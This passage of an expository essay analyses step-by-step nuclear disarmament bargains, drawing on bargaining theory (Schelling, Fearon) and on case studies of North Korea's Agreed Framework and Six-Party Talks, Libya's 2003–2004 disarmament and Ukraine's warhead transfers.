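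When an act cannot be divided, Schelling suggests threatening punishment for the steps leading up to it. Someone who wants to stop a man from kicking a dog should threaten a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it, although the steps do no harm. Negotiators can apply the same idea to rewards, first rewarding a country for providing a list of sites, then for letting inspectors in, then for moving the warheads to a guarded store.

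These preparations have some value because the provider learns from them what exists and where it is. But the recipient must still hand over the warheads, and ten smooth steps beforehand don't make that last exchange any smaller. If that last step accounts for 30 of the 50 that the recipient gives up through restraint, a provider that delivers the benefits in advance must hope that good relations are worth 30 to the recipient. If the provider delivers them afterwards, the recipient must trust the provider for the same amount.

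### When a concession invites the next demand

A recipient may also fear that giving something up will weaken it in the next round of bargaining. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this with two states that share a territory. In each period, one proposes a new division and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's odds of winning a war depend on how much land it already holds, so giving up land weakens a state in later periods.

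In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. The stronger bargainer takes a slice in every period, just small enough that fighting over it is not worthwhile for the other state. Schelling called this "salami tactics". If war would cost the other state two years of income from the whole territory, and that state values next year at 90% of this year, each slice is 2 × (1 − 0.9)² = 0.02, or 2% of the territory. Starting from an equal division, the state disappears after 25 peaceful concessions.

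When small changes in territory have a large effect on the odds of winning a war, the state that starts out weaker loses all or nearly all of its land. When the effect is small, the concessions shrink and the division of territory settles down, because the conceding state grows more determined as it has less left, while its ability to fight declines only slowly.

In the model, the states avoid war as long as they can divide the land as finely as they like and the odds of winning change gradually. Fearon gives the counterexample of two states with a mountain range between them. Once one of them controls land on the far side, its military advantage jumps, and the other may prefer to fight before that happens. Giving up a country's last few nuclear weapons probably causes a similar jump, since losing the only one left may completely change what an enemy would dare to do, while losing the tenth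 hardly matters. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars and in bargaining over issues that affect future power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938.

Dividing a concession into smaller steps can help even when the concession shifts power. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, consider a weaker state that pays a potential attacker to leave it alone. One large payment does not work, because the attacker can take it and attack anyway. A stream of payments can work if both states prefer it to war and it will stop if the attacker attacks. This applies to either side of a nuclear deal, since the provider may be paying to prevent a bomb or the recipient may be making concessions to prevent an air strike.

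If the attacker grows stronger with each payment, the payments have to rise. In one of Schwarz and Sonin's examples, war would at first bring the attacker 1 per period, and the payments climb towards about 1.6 and level off. They show that some stream of payments like this can always keep the peace when both states care only about the average outcome. There may be no such stream when the states are risk-averse, which here means that each further loss hurts more than the one before. In the example where peace fails, war would always give the attacker 2 more than it is currently receiving, so no payment satisfies it, and the victim does better to fight early, before it becomes weaker.

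Threats can also be carried out in instalments, which helps the side making them. Schwarz and Sonin give the example of Eon de Beaumont, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London who had secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. He demanded money and permission to stay in London. The French crown did not take him seriously at first, because publishing the letters would have ruined him too. He then printed a pamphlet with small extracts and vague hints, and France gave him an allowance and let him stay. A recipient that can restart its programme one machine at a time has a similar advantage over one that can only threaten to build a bomb.

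### What more steps cost

A long schedule gives a programme time to grow. Oye notes that the case for repeated exchange assumes that one round does not change what is at stake in the next, a condition he considers quite restrictive in practice. If a recipient hands over one bomb every three months and secretly builds one every two, after thirty months it will have surrendered ten and built fifteen. The usual answer is to freeze the programme first and negotiate the slower steps afterwards. But the provider will probably have to offer something in return for the freeze, and inspectors must be able to find hidden sites.

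Each new step also gives the two sides another chance to disagree. Oye recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union had very different ideas of what violated the terms of détente, their effort to ease tensions in the 1970s. Even when governments agree on what happened, they may struggle to respond in kind. When a rival state cancels a weapon, arms suppliers resist cancelling one in return. Leaders may also find it easier to win support at home for a fixed policy than for one that changes with the other side's behaviour.

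The table shows the trade-off for the invented deal, assuming each pair of steps has a 3% chance of leading to a dispute that ends it.

| Number of equal steps | What good relations must be worth to the recipient at the last step | Chance of completing the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 97% |
| 10 | 5 | 74% |
| 25 | 2 | 47% |
| 50 | 1 | 22% |

The 3% figure is invented, and parties that can pause and resume after a quarrel would do better. But going from one step to ten reduces the required goodwill by 45, while going from ten to fifty reduces it by only 4 more and makes completion much less likely.

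Clear definitions and good monitoring reduce the number of disputes, as Oye suggests. Agreeing at the start on what will be given in return for each step also helps, though that may be hard to negotiate. In *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argues that states must first bargain over the terms of a deal and then enforce it. Expecting to deal with each other for a long time makes enforcement easier, but it can also make states hold out for better terms, since they will have to live with them for longer.

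A recipient can also cheat in small pieces. If the provider can respond only by canceling the whole deal, it may hesitate to act over one late report or one missing machine. In such cases, Schelling writes, retaliation "comes only in the large economy size". He recommends smaller penalties that the provider can impose without a diplomatic breach, such as cutting aid slightly each time the recipient slightly misuses it.

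Both sides must be able to tell when a benefit has been cut. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the aid programme to rebuild Europe, announced that it would give more to countries with especially sound policies and less to those without them. Schelling thought the announcement implausible because the agency had never fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything.

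## What did step-by-step exchange with North Korea achieve?

The United States and its partners gave North Korea energy in exchange for limits on its plutonium programme, first from 1994 to 2002 and again from 2007 to 2009. Both deals centred on the Yongbyon nuclear complex. According to Nikitin (2012), in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, a small reactor there could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. A reprocessing plant on the same site separated the plutonium from the used fuel. In 1994 North Korea was also building two much larger reactors.

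### The 1994 agreement as a schedule

American and North Korean negotiators signed the *Agreed Framework* (1994) in Geneva on 21 October. North Korea would freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle them. In return it would get two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The two governments also agreed to move towards normal relations.

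| Stage | North Korea's step | The providers' step | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a month | Stops its reactor and reprocessing plant and halts work on the larger reactors | A letter of assurance from President Clinton | North Korea, by a little, since it could restart |
| Each year until the first light-water reactor runs | Keeps everything frozen, under inspection | 500,000 tons of fuel oil | Whichever side had performed last, by a few months of fuel or freeze |
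| During construction | Keeps everything frozen | Build most of the first reactor | The providers, by what they had spent on an unfinished plant |
| Before key nuclear components arrive | Gives inspectors a full account of its nuclear material | Deliver the components afterwards | North Korea, which would have opened its records for a reactor that did not yet work |
| The end | Finishes dismantling | Finish both reactors | The providers, if they finished first |

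North Korea began its nuclear freeze when all it had in return was a letter. Clinton (1994), in *Letter of Assurances in Connection with the Agreed Framework*, promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the financing and construction of a reactor, and a supply of energy until the reactor was ready. The letter could not bind Congress or the next president. But North Korea risked little by relying on it, because it could end the freeze by breaking some seals.

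The yearly exchange of fuel for the freeze was the soundest part of the design. North Korea could not return oil it had burned or go back and make the plutonium it had forgone that year. If either side stopped, the other lost at most a few months' worth of oil or restraint. The exchange had no fixed last round until the reactor was running, so neither side had an obvious final round in which to cheat.

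The reactors were riskier for everyone. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to build them and supply the fuel. American money covered only the fuel and the consortium's running costs, while South Korea and Japan paid for most of the construction (Manyin and Nikitin, 2014, *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*). If the project stopped, South Korea and Japan would get nothing back and North Korea would get no electricity.

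The negotiators protected the providers by scheduling the full inspection before the delivery of the nuclear parts. Until then, KEDO would have supplied little more than buildings and ordinary machinery. For North Korea, though, the inspection was probably the most dangerous point in the schedule. It would have to let inspectors work out how much plutonium it had made before 1994, which would end other countries' doubt about whether it had a bomb, and it could not be sure of getting the parts afterwards. The reactors used American designs, so exporting the components required the approval of Congress, and *Light Water Reactors at the Six Party Talks* (Hayes, von Hippel and colleagues, 2005) calls it an open question whether Congress would have given it.

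### How the chain broke

KEDO never got that far. According to its *LWR Turnkey Contract*, builders began excavating for the reactor buildings in September 2001 and poured the foundations in August 2002, though the project was supposed to be finished in 2003. The money also came late. *KEDO funding*, a chart based on the consortium's 2005 annual report, shows contributions for the reactors of about $54 million up to the end of 1999 and more than $1 billion over the next three years.

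North Korea had to accept a full inspection only after enough progress on the reactors, so the providers' delay also postponed the inspection. Eight years after the signing, it was still not required to give a complete account of its plutonium. The delay had in effect given it more time to withhold that information, along with a fair complaint about the reactors.

Fuel shipments often ran late because KEDO had trouble paying for them. From 1998, Congress also required the president to certify progress in nuclear and missile talks before any money went to KEDO. The 1994 agreement did not cover missiles, so Congress was attaching a new condition to a benefit the United States had already promised.

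In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. North Korean officials reportedly admitted this at first but later denied it. North Korea had kept its plutonium plants frozen as agreed, and the 1994 agreement restricted enrichment only indirectly, through a pledge to implement an earlier declaration with South Korea. The Bush administration nevertheless declared North Korea in "material breach". KEDO's members stopped the fuel deliveries in late 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, broke the seals and restarted its reactor. KEDO ended its project to build new reactors for North Korea in May 2006 and blamed North Korea for failing to take the required steps.

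Leon Sigal, a former State Department official, argues that hard-liners in the administration used the intelligence to wreck an agreement they already disliked. His *Can Washington and Seoul Try Dealing With Pyongyang For a Change?* (2010) is the fullest statement of the case against Washington. But the administration had a reasonable argument that continuing to provide benefits after catching a recipient cheating gives every recipient a reason to cheat. And North Korea did turn out to have an enrichment programme, which it acknowledged in 2009.

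Still, stopping the fuel was a poor penalty, because it punished a violation elsewhere by ending the one exchange that was working. The United States had contributed $90.5 million to KEDO in 2002, so it saved roughly that much a year. North Korea got back 8,000 used fuel rods that inspectors had been watching since the 1990s. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimates in slides published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies that the rods held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four or five bombs. Holding back some of the reactor money might have punished North Korea without releasing the rods, although North Korea might not have tolerated that either.

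### What the freeze prevented

North Korea made no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. The small reactor could have produced up to 48 kilograms in that time, at 6 kilograms a year. The two larger reactors would have produced far more if North Korea had finished them, but inspectors found both still unfinished in 2007.

North Korea's plutonium stock grew after the freeze ended, which gives some idea of what the freeze had achieved. By Sigal's account, North Korea had enough plutonium for one or two bombs when George W. Bush took office in 2001 and was verifiably not making more. By October 2006 it had enough for six to eight and had tested a bomb.

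The United States spent about $404 million through KEDO between 1995 and 2003, or roughly $50 million for each year of the freeze. That looks like a good price for keeping North Korea from getting several bombs' worth of plutonium, even though the freeze did nothing about enrichment or the plutonium it already had. South Korea and Japan did much worse, paying most of the cost of two reactors that never produced any power.

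### Reactor first or disarmament first?

The Six-Party Talks were the attempt to replace the failed agreement. In September 2005, the six governments adopted the *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks*, which did not specify when they would discuss a new light-water reactor for North Korea. Within a day, the United States and North Korea had given opposite accounts of the timing.

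At the closing session, the American negotiator, Christopher Hill, read out his government's interpretation, which Hayes and colleagues reproduce. The time to discuss a reactor would come only after North Korea had eliminated all its nuclear weapons and programmes, inspectors had verified this, and North Korea had shown "a sustained commitment to cooperation and transparency". Hill also supported closing KEDO by the end of the year.

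North Korea replied that the United States "should not even dream" of dismantlement before it had provided the reactors (Acronym Institute, *Spokesman for DPRK Foreign Ministry on Six-Party Talks*, 2005). Dawn reported that North Korea's envoy, Kim Gye-gwan, complained to reporters at Beijing airport that the Americans wanted his country to surrender everything, but "there is nothing we should give up first".

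Hayes and colleagues estimated that dismantling the programme might take three months to a year, and certifying that nothing remained would take another one to three years. Under the American sequence, North Korea would wait through both steps before talks about a reactor began. Under the North Korean sequence, the United States would wait at least five years for a reactor to be built, so disarmament would not begin until after Bush had left office. They suggested a compromise in which talks about the reactor would start after dismantlement but before certification, and supply would start after certification.

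They also doubted that North Korea meant its demand literally. Waiting for a finished reactor would have been risky for North Korea too, since it would have had to rely on the next American president to complete the project. They read the statement as an opening bid from a government that wanted a new relationship with the United States more than it wanted electricity. The foreign ministry called the reactor a "physical guarantee for confidence-building". Building it would have been close to the costly signal in Kydd's theory, since a government is unlikely to spend billions on a power station in a country it plans to destroy. But the United States would have been sending this signal while North Korea still had nuclear weapons.

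### The bank in Macau

The next breakdown was over a much smaller sum. North Korea could no longer withdraw roughly $25 million from Banco Delta Asia, a Macau bank that the US Treasury had accused of money laundering. Insook Kim writes in *The Six-Party Talks and President Obama's North Korea Policy* that the dispute deadlocked the talks for more than 18 months. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, while the money was still frozen.

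The United States had spent more than three times that amount on KEDO in 2002 alone, but the frozen accounts mattered to North Korea for more than their size. Sigal describes the Treasury's action as part of a campaign to get banks around the world to freeze North Korea's hard currency, and he thinks it immediately violated the new agreement. Washington could answer that it had given notice, since Hill said at the closing session that the United States would protect itself against "illicit and proliferation activities".

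The two sides had not yet agreed on any scheduled steps, so neither had cheated on one. They had also not agreed which of their existing pressures on each other would stay unchanged during the talks. North Korea saw a new penalty imposed in the same month as a promise of better relations, and concluded that the promise was worthless. A standstill clause, under which neither side adds penalties or weapons activity during the talks, might have prevented this. But it would have required the Americans to tolerate some counterfeiting and money laundering for a while, which would have been hard to defend at home.

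Returning the money was harder than freezing it. Washington agreed to release it in early 2007, but commercial banks were afraid to handle it. It reached North Korea only in June, through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and a bank in Russia. The American negotiators had promised something they could not deliver on their own.

### Fuel for a shutdown, then fuel for disablement

The six governments agreed on their first real schedule on 13 February 2007, in *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007). North Korea would shut down and seal Yongbyon within 60 days and let inspectors back in. The others would begin sending 50,000 tons of fuel oil in the same period. In the next phase North Korea would disable its nuclear facilities and declare all its programmes, in exchange for up to 950,000 tons more, or other aid of the same value.

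Each side's first step was small. The fifty thousand tons of fuel oil was a tenth of what North Korea had received each year under the 1994 agreement, and North Korea could restart the reactor after shutting it down. It missed the April deadline while it waited for the money from Macau, then closed the plants in July, and inspectors confirmed the closure.

In October the governments set out the details of the next phase in *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007). North Korea would disable three plants at Yongbyon and provide "a complete and correct declaration" of its nuclear programmes by 31 December. The United States would take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism and stop applying the Trading with the Enemy Act, a law that restricted commerce with it. It would do so "in parallel with the DPRK's actions", a phrase that set no date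 and did not specify which actions. The parties also did not write down how anyone would check the declaration.

American officials wanted the disablement to be thorough enough that restarting the plants would take about a year. The two sides agreed on eleven steps, which Nikitin lists. Officials at Yongbyon counted twelve, according to a list from Hecker that Arms Control Wonk's *Hecker on Disablement* (2008) reprints. Workers removed furnaces and lathes from the fuel factory. At the reprocessing plant, they cut two of the four steam lines and removed the crane and door mechanisms that let used fuel in. The United States paid for the labour.

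Moving the 8,000 used fuel rods from the reactor to a cooling pond was by far the slowest step, which made it convenient to trade for fuel oil. North Korea could remove the rods faster when oil arrived and more slowly when it didn't, and American technicians on site could count them.

Removing the rods was a form of restraint because it made the reactor harder to restart: North Korea would need to load new fuel. But it also put the old fuel, with its plutonium, in a pond from which North Korea could send it to the reprocessing plant. If the deal failed, the rods would be material for another bomb rather than a step towards disarmament.

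### The exchanges of 2008

By the end of 2007 neither the disablement nor the declaration was complete, and the energy aid was also behind schedule. In June 2008 North Korea complained that it had carried out 80% of the disablement while the other parties had delivered 36% of the aid. It had already slowed the removal of fuel rods to protest the delay.

One reason for the shortfall was that Japan refused to send its share of the fuel until North Korea accounted for Japanese citizens it had kidnapped decades earlier. The five providers had split the million tons equally, so this left 200,000 tons that no one was willing to supply. The governments had agreed in February 2007 that, "in principle", progress on one issue would not affect progress on the others, but this did not oblige Japan to send fuel. Any one of the five providers could therefore set back North Korea's exchange with the rest.

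Meanwhile, American and North Korean negotiators had found a way around the hardest parts of the declaration. North Korea would formally declare its plutonium. In a separate confidential paper, it would "acknowledge" American concerns about uranium enrichment and help to Syria, without confirming or denying them. US officials said North Korea had helped Syria build a reactor that Israel bombed in September 2007. Niksch (2009), in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy*, adds that the declaration reportedly left out the number of bombs and the places where North Korea made and stored them.

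North Korea submitted this declaration on 26 June 2008. On the same day President Bush lifted the Trading with the Enemy Act restrictions and told Congress he intended to remove North Korea from the terrorism list after the required 45 days. On 27 June North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. The demolition was dramatic, but it was a modest concession because experts thought North Korea could rebuild the tower in about six months or find another way to cool the reactor.

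The White House had attached a condition to the seemingly balanced exchange. It would complete North Korea's removal from the list only once the parties had agreed on a verification protocol and begun to carry it out. Eight days earlier, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had explained that the administration was moving up "issues that were to be taken up in phase three, like verification".

One practical reason to want early verification was uncertainty about how much plutonium North Korea had. Press reports put the declared amount at between 30.8 and 38 kilograms, while some American estimates ran to 50 or more. The difference could be enough for two or three bombs. North Korea had handed over more than 18,000 pages of operating records in May, but these could be false. To test them, inspectors would have to take samples at Yongbyon, perhaps by drilling into the reactor's graphite core,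 and work out how much plutonium the reactor had made.

In July the six parties agreed that verification would include site visits, documents and interviews. The United States then proposed a protocol with "full access upon request" to any site in the country. North Korea objected to sampling and to inspections at undeclared sites. The 45 days ended on 11 August, and the United States did not act. On 14 August North Korea stopped the disablement, having completed eight of the eleven steps and removed 4,740 rods from the reactor, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant*.

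In September North Korea went further and asked inspectors to remove their seals from the reprocessing plant, saying it would bring in nuclear material within a week. But it let them stay elsewhere on the site. These moves were measured and easy to reverse, and they won concessions. Hill went to Pyongyang at the start of October with a much more limited plan, under which inspectors would visit undeclared sites only if North Korea consented. On 11 October the United States removed North Korea from the terrorism list. North Korea put the equipment back into storage and began removing rods again.

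Hill brought home only an oral promise about samples. In November North Korea announced that it would do only what the written agreement required, and that this did not include sampling. The State Department then acknowledged that the understanding was oral. At the talks in December, South Korea, Japan and the United States demanded a written commitment and threatened to halt fuel shipments. China and Russia did not join them. Kim Gye-gwan warned that North Korea would "adjust the speed of our disablement work" if the fuel did not come.

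South Korea was due to make the next delivery but withheld it. Its president, Lee Myung-bak, had been elected a year earlier on a harder line towards the North. Some researchers consider this kind of domestic change the main reason such deals fail. North Korea began preparing a rocket in January 2009 and launched it on 5 April, calling it a satellite launch. The UN Security Council condemned the launch. On 14 April North Korea ordered the inspectors to leave and announced that it was no longer bound by any of the agreements. It tested a second nuclear device in May.

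### What had each side delivered by April 2009?

| Party | What it owed by the end of the second phase | What it had delivered |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Shutdown of Yongbyon | Complete in July 2007, three months late |
| North Korea | Eleven disablement steps | Eight complete, and 6,400 of the 8,000 rods out of the reactor |
| North Korea | A complete and correct declaration | A plutonium figure and a list of sites, with no account of its bombs or of enrichment |
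| United States | 200,000 tons of fuel and the end of two sets of sanctions | All of it |
| China and Russia | 200,000 tons each, or the equivalent | All of it |
| South Korea | 200,000 tons, or the equivalent | About 145,000 tons |
| Japan | 200,000 tons, or the equivalent | Nothing |

When the exchange stopped, the providers had delivered about 745,000 of the million tons of fuel, or 75%, according to Manyin and Nikitin. North Korea had completed eight of eleven steps, or 73%. By this crude count, the two sides had completed nearly equal shares of their commitments, which is what action for action should produce.

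The two sides were less equal in what they could take back. North Korea could keep the fuel it had received. The United States had spent $146 million on fuel and about $45 million on disablement, and did not put North Korea back on the terrorism list until 2017. Experts estimated that North Korea could restart the reprocessing plant in six to eight weeks, then extract 7 or 8 kilograms of plutonium from its spent fuel rods in three or four months. Restoring the reactor would take longer, six months to a year. In November 2009, North Korea announced that it had finished reprocessing the rods by the end of August.

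The providers had gained 21 months without plutonium production, in which the reactor would have made about 10 kilograms at its usual rate. The United States paid about twice as much per year for this as it had for the 1994 freeze, partly because it was also paying for disablement. It lost little when the deal collapsed, but it had not bought much either. The parties had not yet negotiated the steps by which North Korea would give up its weapons, or what it would get for them, and had left both to a third phase.

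### Who was to blame?

Sceptics of the talks hold that North Korea was rewarded twice for the same freeze. It agreed in 1994 to shut down Yongbyon in exchange for fuel, later restarted it, and in 2007 accepted fuel for shutting it down again. When the countries providing the fuel asked for a way to check its declaration, it refused the test most likely to expose a false figure.

The first part of this charge is only partly fair. KEDO stopped delivering fuel oil under the 1994 deal before North Korea ended its freeze, so North Korea could say that the other side had broken the deal first. The 2007 deal also required North Korea to disable nuclear facilities, which the 1994 freeze did not.

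Enrichment gives the sceptics a stronger argument. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting Americans a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon, only nineteen months after it had expelled the inspectors. It could hardly have built the plant that fast without years of earlier work, so it was probably developing a substitute for plutonium while it was accepting fuel for giving plutonium up. This lowers the value of the restraint the providers got in return, because a state that closes one of its two routes to a bomb gives up much less than a state that closes its only one.

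On the other account, Washington changed the terms after North Korea had done its part. Sigal notes that the October 2007 agreement did not mention verification, which the parties had left to a later phase, and Rice admitted moving it up. Niksch, who is far more suspicious of North Korea, agrees that neither 2007 agreement included a system for verifying its implementation. North Korea's foreign ministry objected in August 2008 that the country had been promised removal from the list in return for a declaration, and that verification belonged to the final phase. South Korea and Japan then withheld fuel to obtain a concession that was never meant to be a condition of delivering it.

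American officials responded that the North Koreans had accepted in conversation that a declaration could count as "complete and correct" only if others could verify it. That is a sensible reading, since a declaration nobody can check is worth little. But it was another unwritten understanding, and the United States relied on a second one in October with the same result.

The evidence favours Sigal's view that the United States departed from the schedule in 2008. It withheld a promised benefit until it got something that the written agreement did not require at that stage. Whether the schedule was worth keeping is a separate question. North Korea refused to allow samples even at plants it had declared, which suggests that it was hiding something, or at least that it wanted others to remain uncertain about how many bombs it could make. A government that expects an attack has reason to want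 that uncertainty even if it reported its figures honestly.

The negotiators could have included sampling in the October 2007 agreement and offered a separate shipment of fuel in return. North Korea might have refused. The providers would then have known before shipping most of the fuel, but they might have had no deal and lost the months of shutdown. Leaving verification vague made it possible to start, which probably looked like a good trade in 2007. But it delayed the dispute until both sides had already delivered a lot and each could accuse the other of bad faith.

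The United States and North Korea tried a smaller exchange on 29 February 2012. North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile tests and enrichment at Yongbyon, and the United States would provide 240,000 tons of food. Less than three weeks later, North Korea announced that it would launch another satellite. American officials had reportedly warned during the talks that they would treat a satellite launch as a violation, but neither government mentioned satellites when it announced the deal. North Korea launched the rocket in April, and the United States suspended the food aid before sending any. When the two countries' leaders met in Hanoi in 2019, they were still arguing over what the United States should give in return for Yongbyon.

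## What happens when a state gives up its programme before it is paid?

Critics of step-by-step exchange took the record with North Korea as proof that a provider should provide benefits only after the other side has disarmed. John Bolton, Donald Trump's national security adviser, argued for that order in a CBS News interview in the spring of 2018. Asked whether Kim Jong Un had to agree to give away his weapons before getting any concession, Bolton replied, "I think that's right," and cited "the Libya model of 2003-2004" as his example.

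The first argument for back-loading benefits is that it tests whether a state intends to disarm. In *John Bolton on push to rid North Korea of nuclear weapons*, Bolton told Fox News that the summit should be easy to arrange if Kim had made "a strategic decision to give up his entire nuclear weapons program". A government that has really decided to disarm can start shipping equipment within weeks, while one that is stalling will find reasons to wait. Early disarmament also removes the danger while the two sides are still on speaking terms, so if they fall out afterwards, the provider faces a hostile state without a bomb.

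The provider also keeps its bargaining power until the end. The Congressional Research Service's *The February 2019 Trump-Kim Hanoi Summit* reports that some critics of early relief thought easing the UN sanctions of 2016 and 2017 would essentially end the pressure that may have brought North Korea into negotiations.

But this order has the same weakness as the 1946 proposals when used to test intentions. A government may refuse to go first only because it fears being cheated.

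### Libya was paid in stages

In March 2003 Libyan intelligence officials approached their British counterparts and offered to negotiate over Libya's illegal weapons programmes. Washington then explicitly offered to lift US sanctions if Libya verifiably dismantled the programmes, according to Flynt Leverett, a former White House official cited in the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*. The table is based on that chronology and, for 2006, on *Libya* (Blanchard 2006), a report for the US Congress.

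| Date | Libya's step | The United States' step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2003 | Renounces its nuclear and chemical weapons and invites inspectors | Promises "far better" relations if Libya follows through |
| 27 January 2004 | Lets American officials fly out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment | None |
| 26 February 2004 | Continues dismantling | Lifts its travel ban and lets companies negotiate their return |
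| March 2004 | Gives up 13 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and five long-range missiles | Sends its most senior visitor since 1969 |
| 23 April 2004 | Continues dismantling | Allows most trade to resume |
| 28 June 2004 | Continues dismantling | Opens a liaison office in Tripoli |
| 20 September 2004 | Has nearly finished, in the American view | Unfreezes Libyan assets and lifts most remaining sanctions |
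| 31 May to 30 June 2006 | Has given assurances that it will not support terrorism | Restores full relations and takes Libya off its terrorism list |

Libya moved first, but it waited only ten weeks for its first benefit. In March 2004 the US energy secretary said that the January airlift had carried 5% of what the United States would eventually remove, so most of the equipment was probably still in Libya when Washington lifted the travel ban. The Council on Foreign Relations says that Libya's concessions and its rewards both came in stages. The Libya model was closer to action for action, with Libya usually one step ahead, than to complete disarmament before any reward.

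Libya also had some reason to expect benefits in return. In April 1999 it handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, and the UN Security Council immediately suspended its sanctions on Libya.

The United States had been stricter about the order of steps that year, and the resulting delay may have done harm. In secret talks in May 1999, Libya offered to give up its chemical weapons. American officials refused to negotiate about them until Libya had accepted responsibility for the bombing and settled with the victims' families, which took another four years. In the meantime, Libya tried to buy more chemical weapons supplies and received its first advanced centrifuges for enriching uranium. The 1999 offer did not cover nuclear work, so accepting it might not have stopped the centrifuges, but it would have put American officials in the country earlier.

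An American official said in 2005 that Libya had been "amply rewarded", but Libya's later conduct suggests that it was less satisfied. In June 2007 it cancelled a contract with the United States for destroying its chemical weapons, objecting to the terms on financing, liability and ownership of the plant. In November 2009 it suddenly stopped a flight that was due to take its last 5.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to Russia, but let the material go a month later. If Libya was trying to get better terms, it had very little left to withhold.

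An uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, began in February 2011. His forces attacked protesters, the Security Council authorised intervention in March, and NATO aircraft enforced a no-fly zone until rebels killed him in October.

The intervention did not clearly break the 2003 bargain. None of the American steps in the table was a promise to stay out of a Libyan civil war. The closest thing to a security promise was a letter that Britain and Libya signed in June 2006. In it, Britain agreed to seek Security Council action if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons, and to help strengthen Libya's defences.

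Keeping the nuclear programme might not have saved Gaddafi. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges but had received only two, and the IAEA found no evidence that it had started to build a weapon. It would have needed to make fast progress to have a bomb by 2011. But other governments could draw a lesson simply from the fact that Gaddafi gave up his programme and Western aircraft helped to overthrow him less than eight years later.

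### Ukraine traded warheads for fuel

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic (long-range) nuclear warheads and 2,500 tactical (shorter-range) ones in Ukraine. The order of disarmament and payment differed between the two groups, which makes them useful to compare.

Ukraine gave up its tactical nuclear weapons first, with no payment agreed. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), an account by a former American diplomat, describes how President Leonid Kravchuk halted the transfers in March 1992 because he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the weapons it received. Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the work, and by early May the weapons were gone. Ukraine later asked for compensation for the uranium in them. In August 1993 Russia was still refusing to supply fuel in return for that uranium. It agreed to compensate Ukraine in a private letter in January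 1994, and the two governments then agreed that Russia would write off $400–520 million of Ukrainian debt. Ukraine probably got this late payment only because it still held the strategic warheads, which Russia badly wanted.

Ukraine insisted on a schedule for those. Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow. It provided for "simultaneous actions". Within ten months Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. Ukraine would send the rest of the warheads over the same period as Russia sent the rest of the fuel. Ukrainian monitors would again watch the dismantling. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start making the fuel, so the United States advanced it $60 million due under another contract.

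The first 60 warheads left Ukraine in March 1994. Ukraine complained that Russia was slow to respond, and the first fuel arrived in April. Ukraine was exposed for those few weeks, but only slightly, because it still had 97% of its strategic warheads. Officials quoted in the Deseret News article *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament* valued Ukraine's share of the uranium at about $1 billion. If every strategic warhead held a similar amount, the uranium in the first 60 was worth around $30 million.

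Ukraine kept some bargaining power almost to the last day. In May 1996 a quarrel with Russia over the debt write-off threatened to stop the final shipments, but the two governments settled it. The last two trains left on 31 May, a day ahead of the deadline. The United States had committed almost $400 million to help Ukraine destroy missiles, silos and other equipment, according to a White House fact sheet reproduced with the US Department of State's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994).

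### The security promise

Ukraine also wanted protection. On 5 December 1994 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, to refrain from using force or economic coercion against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also promised to seek Security Council help for Ukraine if it faced aggression involving nuclear weapons.

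Ukraine had proposed a treaty with security guarantees, which American officials resisted. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both "guarantee" and "assurance", so the American delegation stated for the negotiating record that the word carried the weaker English meaning, "assurance". Washington and London had promised to respect Ukraine's borders but had not committed to defending them by force. Russia, the neighbour Ukraine was most worried about, could veto any action by the Security Council.

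On paper this benefit came early, since Ukraine had the signed memorandum almost eighteen months before the last warheads left. Russia could not take back fuel rods it had delivered, and if it skipped a delivery, Ukraine could hold back a trainload of warheads. But Russia had to keep its promise to respect Ukraine's borders every year, including all the years after Ukraine had run out of warheads to withhold. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A slower schedule would have helped only if it had lasted for decades.

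Smaller breaches also went unanswered. In 2013 Russia used trade sanctions to discourage Ukraine from signing an agreement with the European Union. This looks like the economic coercion Russia had promised not to use. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*, a review of the deal twenty years later, calls it curious that Ukraine had not invoked the memorandum even then.

### Did Ukraine have a deterrent to give up?

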